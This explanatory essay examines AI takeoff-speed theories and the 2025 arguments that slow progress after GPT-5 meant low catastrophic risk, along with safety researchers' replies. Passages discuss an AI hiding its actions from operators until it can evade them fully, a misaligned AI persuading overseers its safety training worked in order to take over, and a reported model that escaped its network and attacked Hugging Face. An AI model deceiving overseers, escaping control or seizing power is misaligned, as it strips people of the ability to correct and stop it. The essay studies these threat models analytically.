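# Catastrophic AI risk and fast takeoff in the 2025 slowdown arguments

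## What do fast takeoff and catastrophic risk mean?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI leads to mass death, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. An AI-assisted attack that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. The two causes that come up most often are misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm.

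Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People usually call the starting point artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The end point is superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, which is too little time for society to respond. A slow takeoff lasts years, and powerful AI is in wide use before the most powerful AI exists.

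In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, some officials and commentators argued that fears of catastrophe were mistaken because there had been no sudden, self-improving leap to superintelligence. Whether that follows depends on how far catastrophe requires a fast takeoff.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round speeds up the next.

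Good's passage includes no timetable. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recast it as a question about returns, asking how much intelligence an AI gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. Physicists describe such a pile by a number k, roughly how many new neutrons each neutron gives rise to. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one.

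Yudkowsky sketched three cases for AI along the same lines. With k below one, each improvement makes the next so much harder that progress dies out. With k slightly above one, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, and people have some chance to react. With k far above one, the first AI that can make worthwhile improvements to itself rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more computers, and pulls far ahead of people before anyone needs to build a new chip factory. This third case is called a "hard takeoff", or "FOOM" in slang.

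The reactor's k was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A real feedback loop can therefore run at a moderate pace if each round takes long enough. Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point about AI in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She says people who expect a slow takeoff still expect AI to improve AI, but think the loop must also pass through chips, factories and other physical things.

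Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff. The 2008 essay *Hard takeoff* compares self-improvement to a bond. Total earnings grow in a straight line (y = mt) if the holder spends the interest, but they grow exponentially (y = e^(mt)) if the holder reinvests it, because the holding then grows in proportion to its size (dy/dt = my). An AI that rewrites its own thinking has an even tighter feedback loop, and Yudkowsky argued that its improvement should either peter out or explode. In his view, a pace that humans could follow would require an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns. One commenter replied that m can take any value, so the equation has no gap between slow and fast growth. That seems right about the equation, though Yudkowsky's case also drew on other evidence, such as the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans.

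The economist Robin Hanson, one of the best-known sceptics of FOOM, debated Yudkowsky at length that year. Hanson (2008), in *Setting the Stage*, gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. Yet Hanson did not infer that AI was safe. His post opens with a list of points on which the two agreed, and the first is that machine intelligence would be "a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk".

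Others had some reason to treat fast takeoff and catastrophic risk as the same thing. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the purpose of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) as reducing the risk of a catastrophe "resulting from an intelligence explosion". Readers who learned about AI risk from papers like that could reasonably think an intelligence explosion was the only concern.

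### How fast is "slow"?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for the gradualist view and defined a slow takeoff in a way that people could check. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

If output doubles in n years at a steady annual growth rate g, then (1 + g)^n = 2. Doubling in four years requires growth of 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years and adds less than 13% in four. Christiano's "slow" case is thus four years of growth at about six times the normal rate, far faster than any on record, followed by even faster growth.

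The four-to-one ratio is less arbitrary than it looks. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examined estimates of world output going back far into prehistory for any doubling that was not preceded by one at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on much sparser records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have very little precedent, though estimates of prehistoric output are too rough to support firm conclusions.

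Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have nearly as big an impact. Nuclear weapons were the largest historical exception he could name. On this view, the world would already be in upheaval by the time anyone built AGI. He was arguing against people who pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors.

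The word "slow" has caused confusion. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, so Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that policymakers will predictably take "slow" to mean "a long way off". Christiano's claim is close to the reverse, since in his slow takeoff AI changes the world longer before superintelligence arrives than it would in a fast one.

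### Five questions that people run together

A claim that AI progress is slow, or that takeoff is not happening, can be an answer to any of several questions.

- When does advanced AI arrive? Estimates of this are called timelines. AGI could arrive in 2060 and lead to superintelligence a month later, or arrive in 2028 and take ten years. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out a view associated with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on which an early start makes a gradual takeoff more likely.
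- How long does the transition last? Cotra holds the date fixed, supposing that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in 2028, and compares forecasts of what comes next. On the fast view, technologies centuries ahead of ours appear within months of the AI's own leap. On the slow view the world becomes unrecognizable over some years. Many sceptics expect science to go modestly faster, or no faster, which amounts to no takeoff.
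- Does progress come in jumps? This is continuity, and it is about surprise. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out that very rapid progress can follow a predictable curve, while a slow takeoff can include breakthroughs that nobody saw coming.
- Does one system lead, or many? A fast takeoff favours a single leader, because the first project to speed up may leave the rest behind. But five companies with the same methods and similar computers could go through a fast takeoff side by side, and one company that owned most of the chips could stay in front through a slow one.
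- How dangerous is the result? Yudkowsky remarked in the 2013 paper that a hard takeoff is not necessarily bad, since the outcome depends on the AI's goals. And a terrorist group could cause mass death with an AI that had improved by small steps over many years.

The answers are correlated. CeSIA treats a slow takeoff as safer because developers get time to find and fix faults, and most people in the field would agree that this helps to some degree. But a correlation is not enough to support the inference from "no jump so far" to "no serious danger", which requires the answer to the third question to settle the fifth.

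### Why smooth progress can still be fast

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where the height changes little from one millimetre to the next but the overall slope is steep. The blog post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He estimated that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

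Christiano worked through a simpler case in a reply to the essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. In this case, AI output adds to human output, human output stays constant, and AI output multiplies by the same factor every year. The table shows how fast the whole economy grows in the years up to its first one-year doubling.

| Year | Growth if AI output triples yearly | Growth if AI output quadruples yearly |
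| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

If AI output triples, the economy nearly doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary human growth completes the doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples, the economy grows by only about half in those four years, so the takeoff is fast. AI output grows at a constant rate in each column, without a jump, and an economist would see very little change in the first two years of the right-hand column.

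Christiano thought AI output was growing faster than threefold a year, but expected several things to make the takeoff slower than the model implies. For example, people and AI systems produce more together than apart, and the supply of computers cannot grow as quickly as the supply of AI labour. The reply still raised Christiano's odds of a fast takeoff, on the 2018 definition, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of that in worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow.

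In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, Yudkowsky predicted that economic growth would stay near 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, and argued that smooth progress in a technology need not produce smooth effects. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators, and does not want to get caught, has a reason to do nothing suspicious. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason, so a small increase in ability could change its behaviour completely. The argument does not establish how likely this is, but it is enough to show that smooth progress so far does not guarantee smooth consequences.

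### The point of no return

Growth figures may be a poor warning for another reason. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the date to care about is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This is probably a period rather than a single day. The point of no return and faster world economic growth would each follow from certain AI abilities after some delay. Nobody has shown that the abilities are the same or the delays equal, so anyone who expects the two events to coincide needs to explain why.

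Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would probably come before AI sped up the whole economy. New AI abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies then have to design products, test them and build factories. But a single AI that guides a political faction could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. Political and military takeovers can also be quick. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. A misaligned AI might even succeed without conquering anything, by persuading the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which some respected humans would be saying anyway.

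The essay offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and Kokotajlo thinks it was already fairly clear whose culture and people would dominate the world. Yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and Christiano objected to it.

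Christiano also still expected growth to accelerate first. He argued that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than past technologies, so companies will have months or years to deploy each generation before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but unpersuasive, and had allowed from the start that the order could go either way. That concession barely weakens the argument, because if the order is uncertain, ordinary growth figures are weak evidence that people still have time.

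Kokotajlo prefers to define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return: smaller failures that people can learn from, variety among the leading AI systems, widespread alarm, many projects near the front, and a world that has already become strange. One of the essay's scenarios shows how much this definition can differ from Christiano's. A government requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralize its opposition, and the point of no return soon passes. World output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

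## How did slowdown arguments get from slow progress to low risk?

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, posted on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, his main point was that one AI model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched.

According to Sacks, the doomers had assumed a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the evidence was against this. The leading models scored similarly on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and were developing different strengths. Companies also kept overtaking each other with new versions, which "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff. Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected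 a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI. Sacks counted five major American companies at the frontier, though Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, could not tell which five he meant. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, adding that GPT-5 was a good model but counted against the extreme scenarios, including the utopian ones.

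Sacks was more careful in the post than its most famous line suggests. He praised the strong improvement in AI models, wrote that the situation "could change", and acknowledged that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ends. He also warned of a "marriage of corporate and state power" that uses AI for censorship and control, and he valued competition partly as a protection against it.

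In the weeks after GPT-5's release, Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". This claim is about timelines and leaves open how fast a takeoff would be.

### Who drew the policy conclusion?

Sacks's post doesn't mention any law or recommend any policy, but readers could easily draw a policy conclusion from it. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, predicted that month that policymakers would adopt the story of a slowdown. Other writers stated the policy conclusion openly.

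The clearest case appeared in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The article argues that AI progress is "slowing, not accelerating", and that the greater risk may lie in regulating AI "as if science fiction were science fact". Its main evidence is that research fields eventually run into diminishing returns. It also borrows a model from Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008. In this model, the computing power that different tasks require follows a log-normal distribution, so the tasks form a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies computing power by the same amount. Exponential growth in computing power moves AI along that scale at a constant speed, so AI masters few new tasks a year at first, many in the middle, and few again near the end.

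City Journal suggests that AI may already have reached the hard end of the curve. But if AI has not yet passed the peak, the same model predicts that progress will speed up. Only other evidence could show whether AI has passed it, and the article offers little beyond a mention of "preliminary evidence".

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reached a milder conclusion in July, a month before GPT-5 came out. It argued that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI because general intelligence seemed remote. Its evidence included a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Yet it also accepted that generally intelligent systems might quickly become superintelligent by improving themselves, and that people would eventually have to deal with existential risk. Its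 case for waiting depends on general intelligence arriving late, and is compatible with a fast takeoff when it does.

The officials mostly gave other reasons for opposing regulation. In February 2025, six months before GPT-5, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, many Trump officials already thought that people who worried about AI greatly overstated its abilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reported that in September, Krishnan said he did not want California to set the rules for AI, because America was in a race with China and the technology was in an "early era". He still wanted the government involved in some areas, such as testing standards. Sacks made a similar case at Davos the following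 January, where *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) quotes him worrying that 1,200 different state laws would hold back innovation.

None of these arguments depends on a slow takeoff. If anything, the race with China would matter more in a fast takeoff, because a small lead could become decisive. The slowdown argument plausibly made the administration's existing opposition to AI laws easier to defend, but it would be unfair to say that disappointment with GPT-5 caused that opposition.

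### The argument in steps

No single source sets out the whole argument, but a reader could assemble it from Sacks's premises and City Journal's conclusion:

1. The case for catastrophic risk assumes a fast takeoff.
2. No fast takeoff is happening.
3. So the case for catastrophic risk fails.
4. So rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe are unnecessary.

Some arguments for catastrophic AI risk assume a fast takeoff, including Yudkowsky's and the Singularity Institute's early account of its purpose, so Sacks was describing a view that people actually held. But refuting those arguments does not refute the others. For example, Sacks himself fears the joining of corporate and state power, which does not involve a self-improving AI.

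The Trump administration later acted on another danger of this kind. In *Inside White House AI Policy*, a July 2026 episode of the legal podcast Law, disrupted, Krishnan discussed why the government had stepped in over new models from Anthropic. One model was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and officials felt it had caught them by surprise. They wanted time to protect banks, power plants and water systems before hostile states or teenage hackers could use such a model. This danger requires only a capable model and someone willing to misuse it. Krishnan, who had left the White House about a month earlier, still rejected a licensing system.

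The claim that no fast takeoff was happening was true in August 2025. But Sacks called AGI "overhyped" in the same post, and if AI was still short of human level, takeoff had not begun and nobody could have observed its speed. Krishnan's remark has the same consequence, because the further away AGI is, the less today's pace tells us about what happens after it.

The clustering of models is better evidence about whether one system or many will lead than about how fast takeoff will be. It counts against the prediction that a single company would be far ahead by 2025, but much less against a fast takeoff with several leaders.

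"Not yet" also became less reassuring within about a year. Brookings had written that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. By November 2026, the research organisation METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites that finding and a 2022 tournament in which expert forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025, a few weeks before Sacks's post.

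A doubled rate of improvement is not a fast takeoff, and Williams doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. Still, he argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that believers in superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Sacks has changed his view much less. In September 2026 he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

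If both premises are true, one argument for danger fails. To conclude that the danger is low, one would also have to assume that only a fast takeoff could lead to catastrophe. Neither Sacks nor City Journal defends that assumption.

Whether low risk would make the rules unnecessary depends on what they cost and how much risk they remove. City Journal cites an estimate by the economist Will Rinehart that companies spend between $4 billion and $177 billion complying with existing AI regulation. But it also says that current laws in California and Europe govern technology and data rather than AI specifically, so the estimate is a poor guide to what rules against catastrophe would cost.

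Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and that a law's cost is paid once. A law costing $177 billion would break even if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 1.77 percentage points, while a law costing $4 billion would need to cut it by only 0.04 points. The cheaper law could therefore be worth having even if the risk were quite low, but no level of risk would justify paying for a law that didn't reduce it.

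People can also want rules for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025) starts from the same disappointment with GPT-5 and calls for clearer laws and enforceable oversight, partly because sudden product changes had stranded people who relied on it.

### The argument with probabilities

A stronger version of the slowdown argument is that slow progress is evidence against a fast takeoff and so lowers the total risk. This version drops the claim that the doomers have been refuted.

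The numbers here are invented to show how this works. Suppose someone thought before GPT-5 that there was a 40% chance of a fast takeoff, and now thinks the chance is 10%. Suppose they also think that catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening if there is a fast takeoff and a 10% chance if there is not. Their estimates of the total risk are:

- Before: (0.40 × 0.30) + (0.60 × 0.10) = 0.18, or 18%.
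- After: (0.10 × 0.30) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.12, or 12%.

For a person with these beliefs, the risk has fallen by a third, from 18% to 12%, which is substantial good news. But 12% is almost one chance in eight, and few people would call that a low risk of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Most of the risk now comes from worlds without a fast takeoff, which account for three quarters of the 12%, up from a third of the original 18%.

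If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, f the chance of catastrophe given one, and s the chance of catastrophe without one, the total risk is s + p(f − s). Even if p is zero, the risk is still s. The table varies s while keeping the same drop in p, from 40% to 10%, and the same 30% for f.

| Chance of catastrophe without a fast takeoff (s) | Total risk before | Total risk after |
| --- | --- | --- |
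| 0% | 12% | 3% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% |
| 20% | 24% | 21% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

Someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from a runaway AI is in the top rows and should cut their risk estimate by about 70% or more. In the bottom row, the news about takeoff doesn't change the estimate. Sacks and his critics could agree about what GPT-5 showed and still disagree about the remaining risk, because they put different values on s.

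Assuming that the chance of a fast takeoff drops from 40% to 10% also favors the slowdown argument. The odds fall sixfold, from 2:3 to 1:9, so by Bayes' rule the evidence would have to be six times as likely if no fast takeoff is coming as if one is. A cluster of similar models in 2025 seems too weak to meet that standard. Yudkowsky, for example, had expected the economy to look fairly normal until very late. If the observed pattern had a 90% chance of appearing with no fast takeoff ahead and a 60% chance with one, the chance of a fast takeoff would fall from 40% to about 31%, and the total risk from 18% to about 16%.

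A defender of the slowdown argument might do better with evidence about s. The writer Rohit Krishnan offers some in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*. Several governments had treated models as potentially dangerous if their training used more than a set amount of computing power. Companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba then released models above one such threshold, many with very limited safety training by American standards of 2023, and no "worldwide Pentagon hacks" followed. Krishnan expects engineers to make AI safe as they build it, as they did with cars, because nobody would use it otherwise. The essay does not say outright that governments should drop their rules.

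This evidence bears directly on s because it concerns what happens when capable AI spreads at an ordinary pace. But we can infer only so much about stronger models from harmless weak ones. The record has also worsened since 2025. On the July 2026 podcast, Sriram Krishnan described an OpenAI model that had broken out of its network and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

Slow progress could lower s, the risk without a fast takeoff, by giving developers longer to fix faults, or raise it by giving more groups time to get hold of dangerous systems. In the example, ruling out a fast takeoff would lower the remaining risk only from 12% to 10%. Halving s instead, from 10% to 5%, would lower the remaining risk from 12% to 7.5%.

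## What did safety researchers reply?

Some people who replied to Sacks and Krishnan denied that AI progress had slowed. Others said that AI would be dangerous even if progress were gradual or AGI were decades away. In August and September 2025, most people who replied at length began by arguing that progress had not slowed. By December, more safety researchers were stressing that the danger doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon, perhaps because many of them had come to expect AGI slightly later.

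### Had progress slowed?

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, made the most detailed case that AI progress had not stalled. Lovely's August 2025 article, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, argues that people were comparing GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks, and GPT-5 scored 69. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real coding problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

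Some tests, such as the general knowledge test MMLU, could not have shown another big leap after GPT-4. A New Scientist writer had pointed out that GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more, but a model that starts from 86% can gain at most 14 points. METR's "time horizon" does not have this ceiling. It is the length of programming task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model completes half the time. The first three columns below use Obsolete's figures, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

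| Leap | Growth in time horizon | Months between releases | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes (33-fold) | 34 | 6.7 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes (27-fold) | 29 | 6.1 months |

Obsolete concedes that the smaller multiple suggests a relative slowdown, but the slowdown disappears after adjusting for the second leap having taken five months less. The difference between the two doubling times is too small to mean much. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later METR update, the horizons of models released in 2024 and 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

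Transformer added that GPT-5 was not a much bigger model than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap from it. The same issue of the newsletter reported METR's finding that AI agents often write working code that programmers cannot use without further effort. This finding is a good reason to doubt that the models were as useful as their scores implied, but a weaker reason to think progress had slowed, unless the gap between scores and usefulness had also been growing.

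In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) attributed the disappointment to the timing of releases. OpenAI released only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so users got a similar total improvement in smaller steps. Mowshowitz accepted that Krishnan had a reasonable point about AGI if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but he thought that for policy the word should mean years rather than decades. He compared Krishnan's claim to deciding in 1911 that a 1906 warning about the growing risk of a great-power war had been false.

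These replies were right about overall progress, but the sceptics had a point about pretraining, which does seem to have stalled for a while at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. AI companies then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 predicted unseen text about equally well, yet had capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist described progress as slower than he had expected, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time that "reasoning" models arrived, although one of its four measures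 showed no change.

### Does the danger depend on the date?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in August 2025 that some companies were explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that one disappointing model did not change this. "AI isn't there yet, but whatever you call this, it's dangerous," he told Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*.

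In December 2025 Lovely published interviews in MIT Technology Review, drawn from conversations with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces the interviews. Most of the interviewees had slightly lengthened their timelines over the previous year. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." As a group, they still considered AGI possible and extremely dangerous.

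Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that most forecasts of the time until AGI had shrunk from many decades to between a few years and 20 years. In her view, even a real chance of AGI within 30 years would justify having many people work on safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied directly to Sacks and Krishnan, calling their posts "deranged and/or dishonest". This insult does not identify which step of their reasoning fails. Hinton said that others had become worried, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and that China's leaders understood the dangers much better because many of them were engineers. That is some evidence that the concern extends beyond a small subculture, but it does not show whether the concern is correct.

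The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with much of the slowdown story but still wants far more safety work. In September 2025 he wrote in the New York Times that GPT-5 showed scaling had "lost steam". When someone on X asked about AGI in 4 to 15 years, he answered that 8 to 15 was closer to his view and that 4 seemed "awfully unlikely". In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot".

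Russell, Toner and Marcus were all talking about timelines, so their replies answer Krishnan better than they answer Sacks, whose claim was about takeoff. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion when AGI arrives could agree with Toner for that reason that AGI in 30 years deserves urgent attention, but they would have no reply to Sacks if he turned out to be right about takeoff.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, made the same distinction. He thought that whether people's median estimate for AGI is 6 or 15 years away makes little difference to what they should do, though a large chance of AGI within three years matters more. But he thought takeoff speeds were "much more important to argue about when making the case for AI risk". On this view, good evidence against a fast takeoff would weaken his own side's case.

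Obsolete's August article was a long piece about benchmarks, but it ended with an argument that applies however fast AI improves. OpenAI had just released open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safety features, after concluding that they might "marginally" increase biological capabilities. Lovely objected that a company could keep making marginal increases until one of its models could guide someone through starting a pandemic, and that nobody could then recall that model. This argument depends on how dangerous the models eventually become, so it would be just as strong if that took ten years.

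### Christiano's distinction

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had already described ways for humanity to lose control of AI without the sudden coup that many people imagined. In the comments, Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, listed further scenarios. In one, the world has built up a large surplus of computing power before anyone finds the last missing piece of AGI, so progress is sudden once someone finds it.

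Christiano replied that this would compound the danger he had described. He thought it especially important to understand how things could go wrong under something like "business as usual". That would let people separate objections to there being any risk from objections to "exacerbating factors" such as fast takeoff, war and "people being asleep at the wheel".

The previous section used s for the chance of catastrophe without a fast takeoff. Anyone who disputes the value of s has to explain why AI would be safe in that case.

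Later in the same discussion, however, Christiano said that he expected potentially catastrophic AI only shortly before the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world completely, so he was not predicting decades of slow decline. The period that mattered might look brief to an onlooker, perhaps a year or two. He also thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His comment shows that a leading researcher on AI risk had asked critics to treat s as a separate question long before Sacks combined the two, but it does not show that s is high.

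### Did advocates invite the confusion?

Some safety researchers had warned that catastrophe could be only a few years away. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI could become all-powerful by 2027 and then wipe out humanity. Two weeks after GPT-5 came out, Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), in The Atlantic, quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying, "We’re two years away from something we could lose control over." Nate Soares of MIRI told the magazine that there was no time left to develop adequate safeguards. Someone who read only these warnings could easily have thought that slow AI progress in 2027 would refute them.

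Some academic critics understood the case the same way. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) set out to reassess that year's "existential-risk narratives" and chose *AI 2027* and a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. According to El Louadi, both claim that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

Wei Dai had raised this problem in the 2019 discussion, when he told Christiano that a vivid story about one risk might stick in readers' minds until they took it for "the main or only thing they have to worry about". He was discussing a story about a more gradual failure, but his warning applies at least as well to *AI 2027*. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had himself argued in 2020 that people could pass the point of no return during a takeoff that Christiano would call slow.

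Marcus makes the harsher charge that people who kept announcing that AGI was near sped up the race they wanted to slow, by giving the AI companies free publicity and helping convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He also fears that nobody will listen when true AGI does arrive. That fear seems well founded after August 2025. The charge is harder to judge, because the companies were making the same predictions, and officials who came to expect AGI within a year or two could have got the idea from them. Goldman lists several of these predictions, including Sam Altman's statement in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Elon Musk's forecast that AGI might come in 2025 or 2026.

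None of this makes the slowdown argument sound. If advocates lead with their most dramatic scenario and it does not happen, critics can fairly trust those advocates' other forecasts less, but the missed prediction alone does not refute those forecasts.

### What happened to the premise?

In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the newest models had improved by an ordinary step that happened to cross "an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became solvable. Far larger changes followed, and by the end of the year it was much harder to say that AI progress was slow.

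OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how much AI was helping with the company's own research. According to the estimates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. AI was clearly contributing to AI research by then, but agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-eight-hour tasks and needed human help.

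Four days later OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed pretraining loss as a shared yardstick for AI developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analysed the data on 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

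The steep line may have a more mundane explanation than an intelligence explosion. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems around March 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated human research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten again. gw didn't claim that this was definitely true, but argued that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. That seems fair, and the explanation fits the evidence that pretraining had stalled while the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

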